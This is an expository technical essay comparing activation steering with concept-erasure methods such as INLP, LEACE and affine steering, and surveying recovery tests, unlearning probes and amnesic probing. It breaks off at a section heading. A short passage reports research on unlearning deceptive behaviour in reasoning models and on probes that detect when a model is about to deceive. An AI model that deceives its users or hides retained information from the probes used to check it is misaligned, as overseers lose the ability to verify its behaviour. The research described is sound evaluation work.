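A single pair is cheap, but the resulting vector contains everything that distinguishes the two prompts, including whatever has nothing to do with the intended property. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, a paper that has Turner among its authors, report that activation addition does not work consistently for different behaviours and is sensitive to the prompts. Their own method averages over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters at the end, one for the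 behaviour in question, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and one for its opposite. If a(p, y) is the activation at the answer letter for question p and answer y, the steering vector is

v = average over all questions of [a(p, y₊) − a(p, y₋)]

This is the difference in means, computed on paired examples. Because the two prompts in a pair are otherwise identical, the question's topic and wording largely cancel. The letters also cancel if the behaviour corresponds to A about as often as to B. The researchers add a multiple of v to the residual stream at one layer, at every position after the user's prompt. They choose the layer by trying every one.

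Li and colleagues edit individual attention heads instead of the residual stream. Each attention layer has many heads that work in parallel, and each head contributes its own vector to the stream. To find the relevant ones, they took 5,918 pairs of questions and answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that targets common misconceptions, and trained one linear probe per head to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best was right 83.3% of the time. They kept the K heads with the most accurate probes, and for each one computed a direction θ, from the mean activation for false answers to the mean for true ones, and the standard deviation σ of the activations along it. During generation, each selected head's output x becomes

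x + ασθ

The difference in means worked better as θ than the probe's own weights. The method therefore uses probes to select where to intervene and class means to compute what to add.

For the model LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and α = 15, a shift of 15 standard deviations. True and false answers overlap heavily even at a good head, so this shift moves the activation far past the region where true answers normally lie. The added vector is the same for every input, so it can simply go into the layer's bias, a constant the layer already adds. Li and colleagues released a model with the edit built in.

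Zou and colleagues use the term representation engineering for a family of methods. To find a direction for a concept, they insert examples into a template that asks the model to consider the amount of that concept in the text, and record the activation at the last token. They then compute the top principal component of the differences between pairs of activations, which they call the reading vector. Bolukbasi and colleagues found their gender direction the same way, but with word pairs instead of texts and without a template. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so labelled examples are still needed to decide which way is, say, more truthful.

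A reading vector is the same for every input. Zou and colleagues found that a "contrast vector" gave stronger control. This requires running the current input through the model with two opposite instructions and taking the difference between the activations, so the vector changes with the input. The extra computation is a drawback, and they also trained small additions to the model's weights to reproduce the effect without it. Once a vector v is available, they use it in three ways:

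- Linear combination adds or subtracts it: h ± v.
- The piecewise operation pushes an activation further toward the side it is already on: h + sign(h·v)v.
- Projection removes the component along v: h − [(h·v)/(v·v)]v.

The last of these is directional ablation, which is the neutralizing step of hard debiasing without the rescaling. So a single paper presented both addition and removal as options for control. Addition is the most popular, according to the survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025).

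### Why adding a vector erases nothing

In the two-dimensional dataset from the discussion of INLP, two equally common classes have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The first class represents activations with the wanted property. Adding the difference in means, (2, 0), to every vector moves the class means to (3, 0) and (1, 0). The second mean is now where the first used to be, but the first has moved by the same amount, so the gap between them is still 2.

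The covariance with the label doesn't change either. Code the label z as 1 for the first class and −1 for the second. For any fixed vector v,

Cov(x + v, z) = Cov(x, z) + Cov(v, z) = Cov(x, z)

because a constant has zero covariance with everything. In the example it is (1, 0) before and after. Linear guardedness requires this covariance to be zero, so no fixed vector can produce it, whatever its direction or length. The same is true of subtracting one. Subtracting a sycophancy vector may well make a model less sycophantic, but it leaves the sycophantic and non-sycophantic activations exactly as far apart as they were.

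Testing only with a probe trained before the edit can obscure this. Suppose both classes are normally distributed with the same spread. The least-squares probe, which assigns a vector to the first class if 2x₁ − x₂ is above 0, is then right about 92% of the time. After the addition, the average score is 6 in the first class and 2 in the second, so the old probe assigns nearly everything to the first class and its accuracy drops to about 54%. The drop looks like successful erasure, but refitting the probe raises its threshold from 0 to 4 and restores its accuracy to 92%. More powerful classifiers also lose no accuracy once refitted, because subtracting v undoes the edit.

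Projecting out the difference in means closes the gap, and subtraction cannot recover the lost coordinate. With v = (1, 0), the piecewise operation instead pushes most of each class away from the other, widening the gap from 2 to about 3.4.

Addition changes a model's behaviour because the later layers, like the old probe, were fitted to unedited activations and do not adjust when those activations are shifted. They can respond to the shifted second class much as they would normally respond to the first. Because they are nonlinear, they may also lose the distinction between the classes. For instance, a unit that is active only when x₁ is negative would now be inactive for most of the second class. The covariance result therefore holds at the edited layer but is not guaranteed to hold in later layers.

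Erasure has the converse weakness, because it removes a distinction without favouring either side. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about toxicity. Erasing the distinction between toxic and non-toxic text does not necessarily make a model more likely to write non-toxic text, and might even make it write more toxic text. Work on gender bias often aims to make two groups indistinguishable, whereas work on toxicity aims to make the model's output non-toxic.

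### Shifting only one class

An addition can close the gap if it depends on the input. In the example, one can add (2, 0) to the second class only, and leave the first alone. Both means are then (1, 0), so the vectors are linearly guarded and all of them are, on average, where the wanted class was. Singh and colleagues call this affine steering. In general, with a source class that should change and a target class that should not, the edit is

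s(h) = h + μ_target − μ_source if h belongs to the source class, and s(h) = h otherwise

They prove that, among all affine edits of the source class that make the two means equal, a constant shift has the smallest mean squared change. Every such edit has the same average change, μ_target − μ_source. The mean squared change is the squared length of this average plus the variance of the change across vectors. A constant shift changes every vector by the same amount, so this variance is zero and the total is as small as possible.

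Leaving the target class untouched makes the mean squared change larger. In the example it is 2, because half the vectors move by a distance of 2. LEACE and shifting each class halfway both make smaller changes, but they put the two classes in the middle, which is not where steering is meant to put them.

Singh and colleagues present the result as a justification for steering vectors in general, including those of Li and colleagues. The theorem supports the choice of direction, but not two other decisions Li and colleagues make. They add their vector to every input, whether or not the activation already looks truthful, and they shift activations by 15 standard deviations instead of the distance between the means.

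It also assumes that the class of each vector is known, but in practice a classifier has to predict it. For gender in biographies, Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network that was right 96.8% of the time. For toxicity in generated text, they shifted an activation whenever it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. In the two-dimensional example, with normally distributed classes, this second rule fails to shift about 16% of the source class and wrongly shifts about 16% of the target class. The class means end up at about 0.68 and 1.32 on the first coordinate, so roughly a third of the original gap between them remains.

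AlterRep is also an input-dependent addition. With one direction and any α, it replaces the first coordinate with a multiple of its absolute value. In the example, the two classes are mirror images, so their means are equal afterwards. Real classes are rarely so symmetric, and the AlterRep paper does not claim guardedness. Contrast vectors also vary with the input, but nothing constrains how they vary, so they could narrow or widen the gap between the class means.

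Equal means still leave differences in spread. Singh and colleagues therefore derive another edit, which gives the source class the target's covariance as well as its mean. In one dimension, with standard deviations σ_source and σ_target, it is

s(h) = μ_target + (σ_target/σ_source)(h − μ_source)

In more dimensions, a matrix built from the two covariance matrices replaces the ratio. If both classes are normally distributed, the edit makes their distributions identical, so no classifier can separate them. For other distributions, two vectors from the same class are, on average, no closer together after the edit than two from different classes. This partly answers Gonen and Goldberg's objection that words of the same gender stay clustered after debiasing, but vectors could still cluster locally.

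Their experiment on biographies agrees well with the theory. They retrained a profession classifier after each edit and measured the TPR gap, the difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognises members of a profession. With GPT-2 activations, the typical gap fell from 0.168 to 0.093 with LEACE and to 0.094 with the shift in means. Similar results are expected, since both edits equalise the means. Matching the covariances as well reduced the gap to 0.070, but lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points compared with no edit.

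### Setting a level instead of shifting it

Guessing the class of each activation is unnecessary if the edit first removes the concept's component and then puts back a chosen amount. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, give a general formula for this. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean activations with and without a concept, r = μ₊ − μ₋, and proj(h) is the component of h along r, the edit is

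h′ = h − proj(h) + proj(μ₋) + αr

In the example, r is (2, 0) and the edit sets the first coordinate of every vector to 2α − 1. At α = 0 this is −1, the average for vectors without the concept, and at α = 1 it is 1, the average for vectors with it. Contrastive activation addition uses only the last term, so the final component along r depends on its starting value. Directional ablation uses only the subtraction, which sets that component to zero.

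Zero is a reasonable level in the example because it lies halfway between the classes. If every vector had started 5 units further to the right, the means would be 6 and 4, and ablation would move everything to zero, where neither class is found. Marshall and colleagues argue that this is a problem in practice because activations are often far from the origin. Their formula avoids it by using μ₋ as the reference point.

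In the formula, the projection makes the means equal, and the constant terms set where the activations end up. Since constants don't affect covariance, the result is linearly guarded for every α. However, the method has the disadvantages of erasure because it gives all activations the same level of the concept, whatever the context. A plain addition may be preferable if the aim is only to make a behaviour somewhat more common.

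### When steering equals LEACE

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that steering in "erasure mode" is identical to LEACE when the data are standardised, meaning that they have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. Erasure mode replaces h with h − (h·s)s, where s is the difference in means scaled to length 1.

The proof substitutes these assumptions into the LEACE formula, r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − μ). For standardised data, the whitening matrix W is the identity and μ is zero, which leaves x − Qx. With two classes, Q projects onto the difference in means, so Qx is (x·s)s.

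The theorem's new result is that, for standardised data, mean projection is the smallest edit that achieves guardedness. The guardedness itself is not new, since mean projection achieves it for any data. The paper's introduction describes the theorem as an equivalence between LEACE and "the standard steering methodology", which is too broad. Most people use "steering" to mean adding a fixed vector, which cannot equal LEACE because it leaves the covariance with the label unchanged.

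Raw activations are not standardised. The two edits also coincide under somewhat weaker conditions. The overall mean must have no component along s, and the coordinate along s must be uncorrelated with every direction perpendicular to it. The second condition fails in the two-dimensional example, and Marshall and colleagues' point about the origin suggests that the first will often fail too.

Gaintseva and colleagues then replace one concept with another by doubling the subtraction, to h − 2(h·s)s. This reflects every vector to the other side, whereas AlterRep reflects only those on the wrong side. The covariance with the label changes sign. In the example, the two means swap places, the gap remains 2, and a refitted probe works as well as before. They prove that this reflection, too, is the smallest edit of its kind for standardised data.

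A reflection works in both directions, which is often unwanted. When they used it to turn horses into motorcycles in SDXL, an image generator, requests for motorcycles started to produce horses. MidSteer, their own method, asks for something more specific. If z₁ and z₂ mark examples of the source and target concepts, it finds the smallest affine edit f for which

Cov(f(x), z₁) = Cov(x, z₂)

After the edit, activations vary with the source concept as they used to vary with the target concept. If z₂ is constant, the right-hand side is zero and the edit becomes LEACE. In the horse experiment, MidSteer changed the horses about as well as the reflection did, without changing the motorcycles.

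The evidence on safety is harder to interpret. MidSteer lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 without reducing helpfulness when it was used to switch Llama-2-7B-chat from toxicity to helpfulness. But this was at strength 5, and the theorem is about strength 1. At strength 5, the covariance with the source label becomes five times the target's minus four times the source's, which overshoots the condition the edit is supposed to satisfy. The "vanilla steering" in this comparison is also projection-based, so the experiment doesn't show that MidSteer is better than adding a vector.

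### Descent or parallel invention

The mathematics that joins steering to erasure comes from debiasing research. Ravfogel is an author of the papers on INLP, AlterRep, LEACE and affine steering. Belrose, of EleutherAI, is the first author of *LEACE* and co-authored the formula for setting a concept's level. Singh and colleagues note that Belrose independently derived a result similar to theirs in 2023. But most of this work appeared after people had begun steering models by adding directions, and it aimed to explain or improve that practice.

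The papers that introduced the practice mostly cite precursors other than debiasing and concept erasure. Turner and colleagues begin their related-work section with arithmetic on the internal vectors of image generators, where adding a certain direction makes a face smile, and with the word2vec analogies. They then cover controlled text generation, including the methods of Dathathri and Subramani, and describe the work of Li and colleagues as independent. The section does not mention debiasing or concept erasure. Panickssery and colleagues cite the earlier steering papers, but no debiasing or erasure work.

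Li and colleagues came very close to INLP. To plot the activations of a head, they trained a second probe whose direction had to be perpendicular to the first. Such a probe can use only what remains after projecting out the first direction, so this is the second round of INLP. The second probe still did better than chance, and they concluded that truth occupies a subspace rather than a single direction. They credit the technique to a 2023 piece by Roger and don't cite INLP. They may have picked it up indirectly from the debiasing literature, but that literature was evidently not their starting point.

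Zou and colleagues are the exception, since they do cite this literature, and one of them was at EleutherAI. But in their related-work section they cite Bolukbasi and colleagues for finding that embeddings reflect gender bias, not for the method of taking a principal component of differences. One of their tests of a direction is to remove it and measure how much performance suffers. This is the logic of amnesic probing, but they compare it to lesion studies in neuroscience.

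Steering by addition seems to have been largely a parallel invention, which researchers from the erasure literature later connected to their own theory. None of these four related-work sections mentions AlterRep, the closest precedent from the debiasing side, although missing citations can't prove that nobody had read the earlier work. A simpler explanation for the resemblance is that both lines of research go back to word2vec, where differences between word vectors turned out to be meaningful. Bolukbasi and colleagues used such differences to find a direction to remove, and Turner and colleagues used them to find one to add.

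## Tests of whether the attribute can still be recovered

A proof of linear guardedness covers only one family of classifiers and the data used to compute the edit. Researchers therefore run recovery tests, in which they train a new classifier on the edited vectors or look for clusters in them to see whether the attribute can still be detected. Debiasing researchers came to expect such tests after 2018 because the results repeatedly contradicted reports of success. In steering, these tests make sense for only some edits.

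### What survived hard debiasing

Gonen and Goldberg tested the hard-debiased Google News embedding and Zhao and colleagues' GN-GloVe. GN-GloVe is a version of the GloVe embedding trained to concentrate gender information in the last coordinate of each vector, which users could then drop. Both debiasing teams had measured bias by projecting words onto a gender direction.

Since hard debiasing sets that projection to zero for every neutral word, Gonen and Goldberg labelled each word by its projection in the original embedding, and asked whether the debiased vectors still revealed the label. They left out words that the debiasing teams had listed as inherently gendered, such as *mother*, and tried several ways of recovering the rest:

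- They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words and ran k-means, an algorithm that sorts vectors into clusters without seeing any labels.
- They took the 5,000 most biased words, trained a nonlinear classifier (a support vector machine with an RBF kernel) on 1,000 of them, and tested it on the other 4,000.
- For each word, they computed the percentage of male-leaning words among its nearest neighbours and correlated this with the word's original bias.

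| Test | Hard debiasing, before → after | GN-GloVe, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Accuracy of the nonlinear classifier | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |
| Correlation of neighbours with original bias | 0.741 → 0.686 | 0.773 → 0.736 |
| The same correlation for professions only | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |

They also ran the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks, for example, whether male names are closer to career words and female names to family words than they would be if the words were regrouped at random. All three associations they tested were still statistically significant in both embeddings, though after hard debiasing the association between gender and science or art was barely significant (p = 0.0467).

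Hard debiasing moves neutral words very little relative to each other, which makes these results less surprising. Before rescaling, it changes the dot product of two neutral words from w·u to w·u − (w·g)(u·g). For two occupations with the average absolute score of 0.08, the dot product changes by at most 0.0064. For two words with scores of 0.3, it changes by only 0.09. *Nurse* is no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. The original metric could not have detected this because it compares words only with g.

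The tests partly recover ordinary meaning. The most female-leaning words included *mums* and *breastfeeding*, and the most male-leaning included *rookie* and *training_camp*, so a classifier could do well by separating family from sport. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly point out that *chemist* may count as male-leaning by its neighbours after an edit only because it is close to other scientific words, as it should be. Gonen and Goldberg would reply that discrimination is likely to happen through such associations. A résumé-screening program could learn to favour men from stereotypically male words without using the gender direction. I think both points are right, so an embedding could pass all of these tests only by losing some of its ordinary meaning.

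### Fresh classifiers after adversarial training

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) had already shown that a removal method can appear to work better than it does. Elazar and Goldberg trained networks to predict something fairly harmless from a tweet, such as whether its sentiment was positive, while hiding the author's race, gender or age. Their labels for race were a proxy based on dialect. An encoder turned each tweet into a vector. One classifier was trained to predict the sentiment from this vector, and another, the adversary, was trained to predict the attribute. Training updated the encoder to help the first classifier and hinder the second.

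The data were balanced, so guessing would be right half the time. Without an adversary, a new classifier could predict race from the sentiment network's vectors 64.5% of the time. When the network was trained with an adversary, the adversary's accuracy stayed around 50%, as it would if the vectors no longer contained information about race. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, with the same architecture and data as the adversary. At a point where the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, the attacker's was 56.0%. On new tweets, the attacker's accuracy reached 59.7%. In the other three settings, attackers' accuracy ranged from 57.3% to 63.1%.

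In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, attackers could recover the attribute even from the encoder's own training examples, with accuracies from 58.1% to 64.3% on those held out from the attacker's training. The encoder's failure to generalise to new examples therefore does not fully explain the leakage. A plausible explanation is that the encoder only has to beat one adversary that is still learning, whereas the attacker trains against a fixed encoder. Larger adversaries, a heavier penalty and several adversaries at once helped in some settings, but none stopped the leakage completely.

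In one of their experiments, race and sentiment were correlated, so an attacker could have predicted race fairly well just by recognising sentiment. To prevent this, they trained and tested the attacker on balanced data. They advised never trusting the adversary's own score and checking the result with a separately trained attacker, preferably on unseen data.

Gonen and Goldberg expected adversarial debiasing of word embeddings to be as superficial as the methods they tested, but did not check. Kenna (2021) tested it in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*. After adversarial debiasing, clusters matched gender at 66%, compared with 88.9% after hard debiasing of the same embedding, and the neighbour correlation was 0.431 instead of 0.693. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the embedding covered only 1,312 words from Kafka's *Metamorphosis* and Kenna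 does not report testing whether it was still useful after debiasing.

### How INLP answered the critique

Elazar, Gonen and Goldberg all co-wrote the INLP paper, which repeats the tests from 2019. The researchers trained the classifiers on GloVe embeddings of words drawn from the 7,500 most male-leaning, the 7,500 most female-leaning and 7,500 neutral words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy in telling the two genders apart had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. The overlap between clusters and gender fell from 100% to 0.31%, on a scale where zero means the clusters reveal nothing about gender. (The 92.5% for hard debiasing is on a different scale, where chance is about 50%.) The three WEAT associations were no longer significant.

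The improvement depended on which directions were removed, not just how many. A linear classifier was right 54.4% of the time after ten rounds of INLP, but 80.7% of the time after ten differences between hand-picked word pairs were removed.

The cluster result is weaker evidence that gender was removed than it seems. K-means with two clusters assigns each vector to the nearer of two centres, so the boundary between the clusters is a flat plane. If no flat plane separates the genders much better than chance, k-means can't do so either. Gender was still recoverable with tests that can use curved boundaries or local structure. A small neural network recovered it with 85.0% accuracy, and the neighbour correlation for professions fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues reported both results and warned that INLP does not protect an attribute from nonlinear classifiers.

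In a footnote, they added that an RBF classifier, the kind Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) ran this test on the same training and test data in *Shielded Representations*. Their RBF classifier reached 94.42% accuracy, while a linear classifier reached only 55.03%. *Shielded Representations* also reports that all three WEAT associations remained significant after INLP. It is unclear why the two papers disagree. One possible explanation is the width of the RBF kernel, because a poorly chosen width can make the classifier fail on data it would otherwise separate.

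Even if the footnote is correct, it does not show that gender was gone, because a neural network recovered gender from the same vectors. A failed recovery attempt shows only that one kind of classifier failed with the settings and training data it had.

Iskander and colleagues proposed IGBP, which replaces INLP's linear classifiers with small neural networks and moves each vector toward the network's decision boundary. IGBP lowered the RBF classifier's accuracy to 69.89%, while an earlier nonlinear method, which erases a concept with respect to a chosen kernel, had left it at 96.20%. In their tests on BERT's vectors for biographies, a network with two hidden layers predicted gender correctly 99.32% of the time before any edit, 95.77% after INLP and 69.72% after IGBP. IGBP is a large improvement, but it does not come close to full erasure.

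### Probing after a vector has been added

Steering with a constant vector is not meant to remove the attribute, so the method has not failed if a refitted probe at the same layer does as well as before. *Inference-Time Intervention* trains a second probe perpendicular to the first, which resembles a recovery test, but its purpose was to study how the model represents truth, not to check an edit.

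Probes at later layers can show whether the effect of an addition lasts. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that steering at a single layer, with a probe's weights as the vector, did not change the model's behaviour. Probes at a series of layers detected the shift at the edited layer, but it disappeared within a few layers. When the steering was applied at a range of layers instead, the shift lasted to the output.

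They attribute the disappearance to "self-repair", meaning that later layers compensate for the disturbance. The probe results alone don't establish this, because probes at later layers may read along different directions, so the vector could still be present without affecting their scores.

### Refitting the probe after an ablation

Directional ablation is meant to remove information, so a recovery test at the same layer is appropriate. In a common experiment, researchers ablate the direction a probe has found, measure how much worse the model does at its task, and infer whether the model needed the information. This inference assumes that the ablation removed the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested that assumption on small models trained for tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested or whether a string has so far contained an odd number of 1s.

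After the ablation, Jiang trained a new probe on the edited activations. Probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the ablation in one model, and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in another. In 58 of 60 runs, it stayed within 0.02 of the original value. Jiang explains this with a two-dimensional example. Suppose an activation stores the attribute y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads only the first coordinate. Ablating the probe's direction gives (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate.

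The result depends on which direction one ablates. If y is either 1 or −1, the difference in means in this example points along (1, 1), and removing the component along it gives (0, 0). By the LEACE theorem, Jiang's finding therefore doesn't carry over to ablations of the difference in means, at least at the layer and on the data used to compute that difference. A linear probe can't recover the attribute there, so a more informative test would use a nonlinear probe, new data or a different layer.

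Repeatedly removing probe directions, as INLP does, often left the attribute recoverable in Jiang's experiments too. In a transformer trained on brackets, a new probe was still right 31% of the time after Jiang removed 100 of the 128 dimensions, where chance is about 9%. In two pretrained language models that Jiang fine-tuned, with 130 and 160 million parameters, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before the limit of 256 directions, a third of the models' 768 dimensions. Jiang did not test chat models, which are far larger, so these figures may not transfer to them. But the check needs only one extra probe, so it would take little compute on a chat model too.

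### Recovery tests in unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a text, a fact or a skill from a model. It changes the model's weights instead of editing activations at inference, but both it and concept erasure are claimed to remove information, and researchers have tested those claims in much the same way.

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) compares Llama-2 with a version trained to forget the Harry Potter books. On easy questions about the books, probes of the two models' activations were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than Llama-2's own answers. On hard questions, the probes of the unlearned model did somewhat worse, but still better than Llama-2's answers. Probes trained without labels gave much less consistent results. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) trained models on random labels to make them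 forget a skill, then fitted a linear probe at the fifth-last layer. The training hardly affected the probe's accuracy on test examples, and the paper concludes that the forgetting was shallow at best.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, explain how a model can stop giving an answer without losing the information. A model's output probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores its output layer gives to possible next tokens. If moving the final activation along some direction v adds the same amount to every score, the probabilities do not change. The activation can therefore carry any amount of information along v without revealing it in the output. The argument shows that this can happen, but not that any particular unlearning method works this way.

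To show that existing unlearning methods leave information behind, researchers retrained a copy of the model's output layer as a probe to produce the forgotten answers from the activations at each layer. They trained on 80% of the forgotten questions and tested on the rest. One question was about the year of a stag party held by Elton John and David Furnish. Three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the probe at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005, for all three. On most methods and benchmarks, the probes recovered more information than the models' own output revealed.

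Test results for a method called RMU depend on the choice of probe. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU, which pushes activations for hazardous text away from their original values. Reisizadeh and colleagues note that RMU held up well against linear probes on multiple-choice questions, but they found that it leaked more information than competing methods when the probe had to write out an answer. An output layer is also linear, so the difference probably comes from the probe's task rather than from a more complex classifier.

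One weakness of this design is that the probe might learn some of the answers during its own training. One benchmark has 400 questions about only 20 fictitious authors, so many test questions probably concern authors who also appear in the probe's training data. A model never trained on the forgotten text would be a useful baseline, because it would show how many answers the probe can learn or guess without information from the original training.

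Reisizadeh and colleagues also trained models to defeat such probes. This is adversarial training, so, as Elazar and Goldberg warned, a good score against the probes used in training is not enough. The other attacks they tried included brief retraining on some of the forgotten material, which restored much of it in every model they tested on news articles. After this retraining, verbatim recall scored 26.8 with their method and 41.3 with an earlier method designed to resist relearning. Their score is 35% lower, although the paper's text gives the reduction as 61%.

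Some studies measure changes in activations without testing recovery directly. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that activations before and after unlearning have a very high cosine similarity through the first two-thirds of the layers, and cites this as evidence that the knowledge is largely intact. Cosine similarity is a crude measure for this purpose because it barely changes when a small component is removed. If an activation of length 1 has a component of 0.1 along some direction, removing that component leaves a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the original.

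### When a successful probe is misleading

Successful recovery shows that information about the attribute is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. A probe can also succeed by detecting something other than the attribute of interest. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) trained two models, QwQ and R1, to stop a deceptive behaviour. Afterwards, probes could still distinguish two contrasting kinds of prompt with an accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before. But a model that still reads its prompts will represent differences between them. A probe that predicts when the model is about to behave deceptively would be more relevant, but it was barely better than chance even on the original models, so the paper leaves open whether any precursor of the behaviour survived.

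The other, more informative measurement is the average projection of layer 56 activations for one kind of prompt onto the original difference in means. Training changed this average from +176 to −171 in QwQ and from +210 to −126 in R1. It therefore moved the activations to the opposite side, which is closer to steering than to erasure.

A probe can also succeed by memorising which input goes with which label, without finding any general pattern. To check for this, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses a control task. It pairs every probe with an identical one trained on the same activations but with random labels, and each input keeps its random label however the prompt is phrased. If the second probe does almost as well as the first, the first may have only memorised its labels. Without this control, six cases in a task about the colours of objects would have wrongly counted as successful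 recoveries.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) excludes the forgotten material from the probe's training data. The models learn an artificial grammar in which several rules can expand the same symbol, and fine-tuning then removes some of the rules. The researchers train a probe to identify symbols in sequences that use only the remaining rules, and test it on sequences in which a deleted rule has expanded the symbol. High accuracy means that the model still represents the deleted rules in the same way as the others. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the information could survive in a different form.

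Accuracy below chance doesn't show that an attribute has been erased either. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), an edit intended to hide whether a model had memorised a passage made newly fitted probes get almost every label wrong, but reversing their answers would make nearly all of them right. Elazar and Goldberg had already counted accuracy below 50% as leakage for this reason.

A probe can score below chance even when no information about the attribute is left. Suppose two classes each consist of the numbers 1 and −1, so nothing distinguishes them. Each number is held out in turn and assigned to the class whose remaining members have the closer mean. When a 1 is held out, its own class has a mean of −1 and the other class has a mean of 0, so the rule picks the wrong class. The same happens with all four numbers, so the accuracy is 0%. An edit that makes class means equal can produce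 this artefact if the probe's training and test examples both come from the data used to compute the edit. Testing on examples that were not used to compute the edit avoids it.

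## Comparisons with random and matched edits

A recovery test examines only the edited vectors, so it can't show whether the model ever used the attribute or whether the edit damaged something else. To find out, researchers run the edited model and compare its output with the original's. But almost any large change to a network's activations changes its output, usually for the worse, so researchers also need to compare the results with those of a second edit that disturbs the activations about as much but is unrelated to the attribute.

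### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues designed amnesic probing to test whether BERT uses grammatical information when it predicts words. They ran INLP on BERT's last-layer activations, passed the projected activations to the output layer, and counted how often BERT still predicted the right word. If accuracy falls, BERT presumably relied on that information.

"Amnesic Probing" tested six properties: dependency labels (a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject), fine and coarse part-of-speech tags, named-entity labels, and whether a word starts or ends a phrase. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it was about 94% accurate before any edit.

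The experiment has two controls. The random-direction control removes the same number of directions as INLP, chosen at random. The selectivity control restores the property by attaching a 32-number code for the correct tag to each edited vector and training the output layer to use it. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the tag is enough to explain the drop.

| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy after random removal | Accuracy after INLP | Loss beyond random removal | Accuracy after INLP with tags supplied |
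|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 12.31% | 7.05% | 5.26 | 73.78% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 56.47% | 12.31% | 44.16 | 92.68% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 89.65% | 61.92% | 27.73 | 97.26% |
| Named entities | 133 | 92.56% | 83.14% | 9.42 | 96.06% |
| Phrase start | 36 | 93.75% | 94.21% | −0.46 | 96.96% |
| Phrase end | 22 | 93.86% | 94.32% | −0.46 | 96.93% |

Coarse part of speech gives the clearest result. Removing it lowered accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%, a loss of 32.2 points. Removing 264 random directions lowered accuracy by only 4.5 points, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the other 27.7. Supplying the tags raised accuracy to 97.26%.

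In the selectivity control, accuracy with coarse tags is higher than the original 94.12% because the tags and the extra training help even when nothing has been removed. When Elazar and colleagues added the tags to unedited activations and retrained, accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points, so the fair baseline for the control is 97% or 98%. Accuracy with coarse tags reaches this baseline, but accuracy with fine tags, at 92.68%, is about 5 points below it, despite being close to the original 94.12%.

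The result for dependency labels is hard to interpret. INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was enough to lower accuracy to 12.31%. INLP lowered it only about 5 points more than this random control did, and supplying the labels did not restore the original accuracy. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that dependency information is important for word prediction, which the paper still concludes while acknowledging that unrelated features must have been removed too.

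The problem is even clearer in a second version of the experiment, which hid the word that BERT had to predict. For dependency labels, the paper reports removing 820 directions, although the representation has only 768 dimensions. Accuracy was 4.67% after both INLP and random removal. Both edits had removed everything, so the random control was no different from INLP.

When the word was hidden, removing coarse part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy from 56.98% to 33.28%, while random removal lowered it to 54.55%. Supplying the tags raised accuracy to 66.49%, but this selectivity control is less useful here because a hidden word's tag is a clue to the word and would be expected to help anyway.

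The random control also helps interpret results for individual parts of speech. Accuracy on determiners such as *the* fell from 82.29% to 16.64% after INLP, while random removal left it at 83.53%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.91% to 34.26%, and random removal lowered it to 38.94%, so nearly half of the loss on nouns may come from the disturbance that any removal causes. After INLP, BERT also predicted content words in place of function words more often, replacing *and*, *of* and *a* with *rotate*, *say* and *final*. Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb for 3,982, up from 200 before INLP.

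Elazar and colleagues also tested whether a probe's accuracy predicts how much a property matters. A probe could identify phrase starts with 85.12% accuracy, compared with 59.25% from always guessing the majority class, yet removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was close to zero (0.085, p = 0.871).

But the paper's measure of importance includes the damage from removing hundreds of dimensions. Subtracting the random control first, as in the table's fifth column, changes the correlation to about 0.58, so properties that probes predict better tend to matter more. Six properties are too few to establish either correlation. The phrase boundaries are better support for the paper's claim, since one clear case is enough to show that a model doesn't have to use what a probe can find.

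This control removes the same number of directions as INLP but may change the vectors by a different amount. On average, 264 random dimensions out of 768 contain 34% of a vector's squared length. The directions INLP picks could contain much more or much less, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others. A stricter control would also match how far the edit moves the vectors.

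### Removing fewer dimensions

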